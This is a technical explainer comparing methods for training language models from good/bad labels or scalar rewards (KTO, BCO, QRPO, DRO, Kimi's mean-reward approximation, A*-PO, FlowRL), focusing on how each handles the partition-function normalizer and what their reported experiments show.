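Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) is the best-known method for learning from good/bad labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024), basing it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and they feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

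KTO treats the log-ratio reward as the outcome and uses the logistic function as the value function, because the original power function is numerically unstable. With z₀ for the reference point, let

t = s_θ(x,y) − βz₀

The loss for one response is then

- λ_D [1 − σ(t)] if the label is good
- λ_U [1 − σ(−t)] if the label is bad

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. Developers can change them when one label is much more common than the other or when avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones.

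The reference point is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy:

z₀ = KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The term z₀ is the average log-ratio over the responses that the policy would write to the prompt. Each training step treats z₀ as a constant, so gradients don't pass through it. If an update raises the probability of good responses only by moving the whole policy away from π_ref, z₀ rises too, which reduces the gain.

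Computing z₀ this way would mean sampling new responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in a microbatch, the small group of examples that a processor handles at once. It pairs each prompt with the next example's response, and the last prompt with the first response. With m examples and y_{m+1} = y₁, the estimate is

ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) Σ_i log[π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i)] )

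Every example in the microbatch uses the same value of z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid pairing prompts with their own responses in the estimate because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased and that clamping it at zero adds an upward bias while reducing variance. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) defines z₀ as an average over prompts, which makes it explicit that examples share one value.

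### The reference point is not the normalizer

In KTO, z₀ is an average log-ratio over responses that belong to other prompts, and it approximates a KL divergence, not log Z(x). Some accounts mistakenly treat it as an estimate of the normalizer. Wang and colleagues write that KTO estimates Z(x) by averaging over several samples, and *UFT* (2024) specifies that these are several responses to the same prompt.

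The two quantities are related. Averaging the inverted formula over the responses of the optimal policy gives

βz₀ = E_π*[r(x,y)] − β log Z(x)

In the example, the average reward under the optimal policy is 0.866 and β log Z(x) is 0.693, so z₀ is 0.173. If all the rewards rise by 5, β log Z(x) also rises by 5 but z₀ stays at 0.173, so z₀ doesn't determine β log Z(x). It also enters with the opposite sign, because the label model adds β log Z(x) to the log-ratio reward, whereas KTO subtracts βz₀.

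Combining this equation with the inverted formula shows what KTO measures at the optimal policy:

t = r(x,y) − E_π*[r(x,y)]

This is the response's reward minus the average reward of the policy's own responses. With the exact z₀ for each prompt, the normalizer cancels because KTO centres the reward, as GVPO does within a group. But centring changes what the label means. The model would be appropriate if users called an answer good when it was better than the policy's usual answer to that prompt. If they apply a fixed standard, the model gives the wrong probabilities. In the example, t implies that users mark C as good 63% of the time instead of 80%.

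The practical estimate averages over other prompts, so it doesn't centre each prompt's rewards. If we used the full rewards, subtracting this average would leave the difference between this prompt's β log Z(x) and the average β log Z for the other prompts.

### What KTO optimizes

Even with a perfect reference point, KTO wouldn't recover the probabilities behind the labels. Suppose a fraction p of users marks a response as good, and λ_D = λ_U = 1. The average loss is

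p[1 − σ(t)] + (1 − p)σ(t) = p − (2p − 1)σ(t)

A larger t always lowers the KTO loss if p is above one half, and a smaller t always lowers it if p is below one half. The loss therefore pushes each response toward its majority label, whereas the logistic loss is minimized where σ(t) = p. This push is limited only because probabilities must sum to one and the gradient shrinks as t moves away from zero.

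Suppose labels in the example follow σ(r), the three responses appear equally often, and training uses the exact z₀ with a separate logit for each response. KTO then converges to about (0, 0.35, 0.65), while the optimal policy is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). A's probability falls to about zero because its equal numbers of good and bad labels push it neither up nor down, while B and C gain probability. If every reward rises by 5, the solution becomes (0.32, 0.34, 0.34), although the optimal policy stays the same. KTO's solution therefore depends on the absolute level of the rewards, but KTO doesn't recover that level.

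Ethayarajh and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 concerns the same shift. It assumes a logistic value function and a reference point that stays fixed when the reward changes to another in its equivalence class. Two rewards in the same class then give the same optimal policy and Bradley–Terry preferences but different values σ(β(r − z₀)). The proof adds a constant to every reward. In the example, with z₀ = 0.173, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of C from 0.77 to 0.998.

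This result depends on the assumption that the reference point stays fixed when a constant is added to the reward. If the reference point were the average reward, it would rise by the same constant and the values wouldn't change. The theorem shows that comparisons can't determine these values, but it doesn't show that KTO can, because KTO's reward is the log-ratio, which is identical for both reward functions in the class.

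KTO's bounded loss may still have practical advantages. The gradient for one response is proportional to σ(t)σ(−t), which is largest at t = 0 and approaches zero as |t| grows. A mislabeled response with an extreme log-ratio therefore has little influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that correct examples that are hard to learn may also have little influence.

### KTO with one response per prompt

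Academic datasets mostly contain comparisons, so tests of KTO usually label the preferred response good and the rejected one bad. The two updates for a prompt then have opposite signs, so an error that shifts both rewards equally partly cancels. A stricter test prevents this by keeping only one response per prompt.

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran this test on Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the UltraFeedback dataset. They also tried KTO with z₀ set to zero, and with −log σ(t) instead of 1 − σ(t) as the loss for a good label. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains varied reasoning tasks.

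| Method | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| KTO with the logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 7.4 |

With half the data and no pairs, KTO beat DPO on three of the four tests. Removing z₀ lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, but KTO kept most of its advantage over DPO. Changing the shape of the loss lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points, so the bounded loss seems to matter more than the reference point. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 problems. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the effect of z₀ on that test could be chance.

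A second test trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant. Keeping only one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's own responses. DPO won 60.0% of these comparisons, KTO with all the responses won 65.2%, and KTO with one response per prompt won 63.1%. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points in each direction, so these results don't establish a difference. In a separate human evaluation of 214 answers from each model, KTO trained on all the responses won 72.9% and DPO won 62.1%, a statistically significant difference.

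KTO also tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad labels. After the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers even recommend setting z₀ to zero when the starting model has already been trained on the same good responses, since the estimate then quickly approaches zero anyway.

### Binary classifier optimization

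Binary classifier optimization (BCO) connects good/bad labels to DPO through an inequality. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), the log-ratio reward serves as the input to a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. For a pair, let a be the log-ratio reward of the preferred response and b that of the rejected one. Then

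−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the classifier's loss. To see why the inequality holds, write each side as a logarithm. The left side is log(1 + e^{b−a}), and the right side is

log[(1 + e^{−a})(1 + e^b)] = log(1 + e^{b−a} + e^{−a} + e^b)

The extra terms e^{−a} and e^b are positive, so the right side is always larger. The right side also splits into one part for each response, so a developer can compute it from separate collections of good and bad responses.

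Subtracting a constant δ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but turns the extra terms into e^{−(a−δ)} + e^{b−δ}. Their sum is smallest when δ is the midpoint of the two rewards, (a + b)/2. For C and A at the optimal policy in the example, a = ln 2 and b = −ln 2, so this midpoint is zero. At δ = 0, the DPO loss is 0.22 and the bound is 0.81. At δ = 1, the loss is still 0.22, but the bound rises to 1.03.

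Unpaired data have no midpoint for each prompt, so BCO uses one for the whole dataset:

δ = ½ ( E_good[s_θ(x,y)] + E_bad[s_θ(x,y)] )

The loss is −log σ(s_θ − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − s_θ) for a bad one. A moving average keeps δ stable during training.

Minimizing a bound on the DPO loss doesn't guarantee the same solution as minimizing the loss itself. Suppose people compare only B and C, two thirds prefer C, and a developer turns each comparison into two labels, good for the preferred response and bad for the other. C is labeled good two thirds of the time and B one third, so the classifier's loss is smallest when s_θ − δ is ln 2 for C and −ln 2 for B. The margin between them is ln 4, twice the true reward difference of ln 2, which implies that C beats B with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3. The logistic regression with separate intercepts described earlier doubles the difference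 in the same way.

### Why a constant shift is not enough

If δ were the midpoint for each prompt separately, the BCO loss would depend only on the margin, and the normalizer would cancel. A single δ for all prompts doesn't cancel it. To match labels that follow σ(r), −δ would have to equal β log Z(x) on every prompt.

The two prompts from the previous section have the same log-ratio rewards but normalizers of 2 and 8, so −δ should be ln 2 for the first and ln 8 for the second. With the compromise −δ = ln 4, the optimal policy implies that users mark A as good with probability 2/3 on both prompts, but the true probabilities are 1/2 and 4/5. Training would therefore push against every response to the first prompt and in favor of every response to the second, even though the policy was optimal on both.

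BCO sets δ by averaging log-ratio rewards, which already lack the prompt's absolute level, rather than by matching the labels. At the optimal policy, its formula gives about −0.05 for the first prompt alone and −0.11 for the second, but the required values are −0.69 and −2.08.

The bound also requires good and bad responses to come from the same distribution of prompts. In real feedback, some kinds of prompt get more bad labels than others. An earlier version of the paper corrected for this by weighting the responses with a classifier that predicted the label from the prompt alone. A 1.6-billion-parameter model won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo with neither correction, 13.8% with δ alone, 14.8% with the weights alone and 16.2% with both. The weights balance the mix of prompts but don't give each prompt its own shift.

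Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, apply BCO to another kind of unpaired data, treating one user's past writing as good and other users' writing as bad. They warn that δ drifts toward the more common label when the two groups differ in size, so they track each group's average reward separately. The drift occurs if a program pools all the rewards in a batch. For example, if good responses have an average reward of 1, bad ones have an average of −1, and there are nine bad responses for each good one, the pooled average is −0.8. The formula above gives zero because it averages each group first.

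### Comparisons with DPO

Jung and colleagues compared BCO, KTO and DPO on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. On two datasets of comparisons, BCO performed about as well as DPO, while KTO and the classifier loss without δ generally did worse. They then turned HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores into labels, counting the top score of 4 as good and anything lower as bad. On this data, BCO beat DPO on all four models, and KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones.

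Jung and colleagues attribute part of KTO's weakness to clamping the estimate of z₀ at zero. The true z₀ is never negative, but the average log-ratio can be negative over responses that the policy didn't generate. In the example, the optimal policy's average log-ratio is 0.173 over its own responses and −0.173 over the reference policy's. The clamp sets the estimate to zero in the second case, and they argue that this keeps the policy too close to π_ref.

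With BCO's logarithmic loss, the model also keeps learning from badly fitted examples. At t = −4, a good response gets a weight of 0.98 in BCO but 0.02 in KTO. Yet in the KTO experiments, a similar logarithmic loss did much worse than KTO's bounded loss. The two papers used different models, data and reference points, so neither loss shape is clearly better. PRO, which also accepts single labels, outscored KTO in the tests described earlier.

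*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) argues that DPO fails when good and bad responses are nearly identical, such as two calls to a software tool that differ in one parameter. The gradients of the two responses then largely cancel. KTO doesn't require paired responses, but if its data includes both calls with similar weights, their updates cancel in much the same way.

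Most comparisons give KTO the same responses as DPO. *Humanline* (2025) splits each DPO pair into two labeled responses and doubles KTO's batch size so that both methods take the same number of steps. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), both methods used one pool of programs, labeled by whether they passed their tests. KTO scored higher than DPO on five of seven measures and lower on two, but the largest gap was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the pool contained passing and failing programs for the same problems, these results are weak evidence about how the methods compare when feedback covers only one response per prompt.

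## Estimating, learning or fixing the normalizer

KTO and BCO apply the same shift to many prompts, although the exact formula has a separate β log Z(x) for each. To keep a separate term for each prompt, a developer can estimate Z(x) from samples, choose a reward that gives Z(x) a simple formula, or train a network to predict it.

### Estimating Z(x) from samples

The sum that defines Z(x) weights each exponential by π_ref(y|x), so it is an average over the reference policy's own responses:

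Z(x) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ]

A developer can estimate Z without listing every possible response by drawing n responses from the reference policy, scoring them and averaging the exponentials. But rare responses can make up nearly all of this average. In the running example with β = 1, A, B and C contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to Z = 2. With β = 0.1, they contribute 0.5, 256 and 262,144, so any sample without C gives an estimate more than 250 times too small. C has a reference probability of 0.25, but the best responses of a real model can be far rarer.

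Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate the error for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The variance of the estimate, divided by Z², is

[exp(σ²/β²) − 1] / n

For standard normal rewards (σ = 1), the relative variance of a single sample is therefore exp(1/β²) − 1. At β = 0.1 this is about e¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁴³, and it takes that many samples just to reduce the standard deviation to the size of Z. The paper gives about 10⁴⁰, a loose rounding of e¹⁰⁰ that is too low by a factor of about 2,700, though drawing either number of samples is infeasible.

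The error depends on the ratio of σ to β. If the two are equal, 172 samples give a relative standard deviation of 10%.

The variance also overstates the number of samples needed, because it depends on even rarer responses than Z does. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, most of Z comes from rewards near 10, and a standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. Smaller samples nearly always give an estimate that is too low. The true β log Z is 5, but the estimate can't exceed the highest reward in the sample, which is typically about 3.2 for 1,000 samples.

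The problem is milder when rewards have an upper limit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy answers correctly with probability p. The exponential is exp(1/β) for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, so

Z(x) = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

The only unknown is p. For small β, the relative variance of one sample is close to (1 − p)/p, so hard prompts need the most samples. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.01, β log Z is 0.54. A sample of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. A sample with one correct answer gives 0.79. The estimate of Z is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average when the sample is small, so the estimates of β log Z average only 0.06.

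### Quantile reward policy optimization

Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference policy's responses. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, replaces the reward with one whose distribution is the same for every prompt. The new reward is the response's quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = Pr_{y′∼π_ref}[ r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ]

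If the original reward is continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For example, 30% of responses have a quantile of at most 0.3. The normalizer for the new reward is therefore

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

This number doesn't depend on the prompt, so a loss on single responses can include it exactly:

[ R_q(x,y) − β log Z − s_θ(x,y) ]²

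Before training, the reference policy generates n responses to each prompt, and a reward model or other scoring program scores them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of these n scores that are no higher than its own score. Training then minimizes the loss by gradient descent. The training responses can come from any source, and one per prompt is enough.

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so a response gains probability under the optimal policy only if it scores above the 77th percentile. The best possible response has a log-ratio reward of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, which makes it about ten times as probable as before. The worst becomes about 2,200 times less probable. For small β, the largest possible increase is a factor of about 1/β.

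The threshold also predicts when the probabilities of preferred responses should fall. On one preference dataset, preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, training raised the average log-ratio of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With β of 0.01 or less, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both average log-ratios fell.

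Estimating a quantile is much easier than estimating Z. The estimate from n reference responses is unbiased, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true quantile. With ten responses, the standard deviation is at most 0.16.

### What the QRPO experiments found

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and used a validation set to choose the best for each combination of model and dataset. The same reward model supplied both the scores and the preference labels. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

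| Model and dataset | Starting model | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads clearly on Llama but has little or no advantage on Mistral. Without the length adjustment, DPO beat it on both Mistral datasets.

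In a second test, models wrote solutions to LeetCode programming problems, and the reward was the share of test cases passed. The average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO, 26.1% with REBEL and 22.3% with SimPO. The paper attributes QRPO's lead to its use of absolute scores, which preference data doesn't include. But REBEL, which uses differences between numerical scores, did worse than DPO.

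The best chat results came from β = 0.0003, a setting where the theory poorly predicts what training does. The threshold at that β is 0.998, so in theory nearly every response below the top should lose probability. The best models also used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that training with small β relies on the network to move probability toward better responses, and they saw sharp declines after rapid early gains.

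More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy, especially at β = 0.1. They made little difference when a stronger model had written the training responses, most of which scored near the top of the reference distribution.

### What the quantile changes

QRPO trains on single responses, but each response's quantile depends on how its score compares with the scores of reference responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every quantile unchanged. A single thumbs-up is not enough for QRPO, because the developer also needs a way to score the reference responses.

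Using quantiles also changes the objective, because they preserve the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. In the running example, the rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy for these quantiles is about (0.41, 0.26, 0.33) instead of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Raising C's original reward to 100 would not change this policy.

A developer can restore some of the shape by applying a function f to the quantile. The normalizer is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, which is still the same for every prompt. If f(t) = log t, the normalizer equals β/(β + 1). The optimal policy then matches best-of-N sampling, which draws N = 1/β + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. In preliminary tests, this choice of f did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

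The uniform formula doesn't hold in the example because, with only three responses, the quantiles aren't uniform. The normalizer is 2.03, while the formula gives 1.72. For right/wrong rewards, a wrong answer has quantile 1 − p and a correct one has quantile 1, so the normalizer again depends on p. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value from samples.

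### Direct reward optimization

Direct reward optimization (DRO) keeps the original reward and learns the missing term. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a value function V(x) alongside the policy, with the loss

½ [ r(x,y) − V(x) − s_θ(x,y) ]²

The pair π* and V(x) = β log Z(x) is the only one that minimizes the average loss, provided the data distribution covers every response the reference policy can produce. The condition and the proof are essentially the same as for GVPO.

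For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − s_θ over the responses to that prompt in the data. GVPO subtracts the same average, calculated within a group of responses. DRO estimates V(x) with a network instead, so it can train on data with a single response per prompt.

Data with only one response per prompt don't meet the coverage condition, however. Setting V(x) equal to that response's reward and leaving the policy unchanged gives zero loss, so the model learns nothing. DRO can learn from such data only if the value network predicts similar values for similar prompts instead of memorizing each rating. A response then gains probability if its rating is higher than the network predicts for that kind of prompt.

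Errors in V matter more when β is small. If V(x) is too low by 0.1 and β = 0.1, a policy that fits the data exactly makes every rated response to that prompt e, or about 2.7, times as probable as it should be. This error would not affect the average gradient if the responses came from the current policy, as in RLHF, but DRO's responses come from a fixed dataset, so V does more than reduce noise.

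Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models, and another language model, PaLM 2, judged the answers. The table gives win rates.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO trained on numerical scores, while KTO received only labels for whether each response scored above or below its batch's average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned normalizer. UltraFeedback also has several responses for many of its prompts, so it doesn't test the setting where each prompt has only one rated response.

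Richemond and colleagues also tested the normalizer more directly by replacing the separate value for each prompt with a single value for each batch, as if all its prompts had the same normalizer. The win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%, and the version with separate values won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version. Using one network for both the policy and the values lowered the win rate much more, to 55.5%. DRO therefore needs a second large network, which removes part of DPO's advantage over RLHF.

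### The mean-reward approximation in Kimi k1.5

Reinforcement-learning methods for mathematics and programming often sample several answers to each prompt, which provides more information about Z(x). *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the method behind Moonshot AI's reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and K2. Each round uses the previous round's policy as the reference. The method fits the log-ratio reward to r(x,y) minus the average reward of the sampled answers, so the average replaces β log Z(x).

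As shown earlier, β log Z(x) is the objective's maximum over all policies. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so its average reward is at most β log Z(x). The gap, β KL(π_ref‖π*), can be large at the values of β used in practice. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) bounds log Z(x) from below in the same way, with a teacher model in place of the reference policy.

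Subtracting too small a normalizer makes every answer's target too high, and no policy can meet all these targets because its probabilities must sum to one. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy that fits the targets best is the exact optimum of a different objective, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. For right/wrong rewards, the strength of the added penalty approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β goes to zero, so it still restrains the policy when the KL penalty has almost vanished.

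The next table shows the effect of one ideal update with β = 0.1, assuming unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution.

| Success rate before | β log Z | Average reward | Success rate after, exact Z | Success rate after, average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 99.96% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

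The approximation slows learning most on hard prompts, where an estimate of Z is least reliable. Suppose p is 0.01 and one of 16 sampled answers is correct. The estimate of Z is then about 1,400 instead of its true value of 221, so the target probability for each wrong answer is about 1/1,400 of its previous value. With the average reward, the target is about half the previous value.

Xu and colleagues found that training with a direct estimate of Z was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β, while the mean-reward method remained stable. At its best settings, the mean-reward method averaged 19.6% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 13.8% for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 44.0% and GRPO scored 32.2%, but GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO, also reached 44.0%. A biased approximation can therefore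 work better than a direct estimate when samples are few. GVPO avoids the bias by centring the log-ratios as well as the rewards.

### Estimating the value before training

A\*-PO, a method that Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduced for problems with right/wrong rewards, does estimate Z(x) from samples. Before training, the reference policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the method calculates

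V̂(x) = β₁ log[ (1/8) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β₁) ]

During training, the current policy generates one new answer per prompt, and the loss is [r − V̂(x) − s_θ(x,y)]². The theory assumes that the reference policy's success rate is above some positive minimum on every prompt, which limits the bias of V̂.

The implementation departs from the exact formula by using β₁ = 0.5 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for the loss. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the value is 0.25 with β₁ and 0.998 with β. Because the answers come from the current policy, any term that depends only on the prompt drops out of the expected gradient at the first step on each batch, and V̂ then mainly affects the noise in the updates. If training used a fixed dataset, the gap of about 0.75 would make the target badly wrong, since dividing it by 0.001 gives an error of about 750 in the log-ratio.

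The quality of V̂ still affected the results in the experiments. Training rewards generally rose as the number of reference answers grew from 1 to 32, although accuracy on the MATH500 test leveled off at about eight. Lowering β₁ as far as 1/8 also helped.

A\*-PO's main benefit was speed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it on competition mathematics scored 76.2% on MATH500 after 11.0 hours, including the time to generate the reference answers. GRPO reached 73.2% in 20.2 hours and REBEL 74.6% in 14.7 hours. With smaller models, A\*-PO was about as accurate as the other methods. Removing prompts that the reference policy had failed on all eight attempts cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

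*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) applies the same estimate to answers from an older copy of the policy, which also serves as the reference. Its method, OAPL, recalculates V̂ from each new group of answers. Because the answers no longer come from the current policy, errors in V̂ don't drop out of the gradient as they do in A\*-PO. Training still worked when the copy was up to 400 gradient updates old. On a programming benchmark, OAPL matched DeepCoder, a model trained with a modified form of GRPO, while using about a third as many generated answers.

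### The learned partition function in FlowRL

FlowRL, like DRO, learns the normalizer, but with a much smaller network. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, feed the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt into a three-layer network that predicts log Z(x). The method takes its loss from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. Before any adjustments, the loss is

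[ log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ]²

where φ stands for the small network's weights. This is DRO's loss divided by β², apart from a constant, with V = β log Z_φ. The paper writes β for the number that multiplies the reward and sets it to 15, which corresponds to 1/15 in the notation used here.

Two adjustments change what the network learns. FlowRL subtracts the average from the rewards in each group of answers and divides by their standard deviation, so Z_φ belongs to the rescaled rewards. It also divides the log-ratio by the length of the answer. If r̂ is the rescaled reward, the loss is then zero when

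π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| r̂(x,y)/β) / Z_φ(x)^|y|

Because of the power |y|, the divisor differs between answers of different lengths. Z_φ(x) is therefore no longer the partition function of the original objective, although the paper calls it that.

On six mathematics tests, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, respectively, but on the AMC test it scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. FlowRL also led on three programming benchmarks, and a language model judged its solutions more diverse. The main ablation tests concern β and the weights that correct for answers from an older policy. Without those weights, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell to 26.7%. None of these tests replaces the learned normalizer with a simpler estimate, so they don't show how much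 the normalizer contributes.

### Costs and errors of the methods

The table compares what each method needs and where its errors come from. Sample counts are those used in the experiments above.

| Method | Extra samples per prompt | Extra network | Bias | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QRPO | 1 to 20 scored reference responses | None | None in the normalizer for continuous rewards, but the objective changes | At most 1/(4n) in the quantile |
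| DRO | None | A separate large network | Depends on errors in V, which small β magnifies | No sampling noise in Z, but V depends on the training data |
| Mean reward | A group of 16 answers, also used for training | None | Too low, especially on hard prompts with small β | Low: p(1 − p)/n for right/wrong rewards |
| A\*-PO | 8 reference answers | None | Too low on average, and calculated with a different β | High when correct answers are rare |
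| FlowRL | A group of 8 answers, also used for training | A small three-layer network | Length weighting changes the meaning of Z | Not measured separately |

DRO is the only one of these methods that can train solely on an existing set of individually rated responses. The others need a reward function that can score new responses, which a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't provide.
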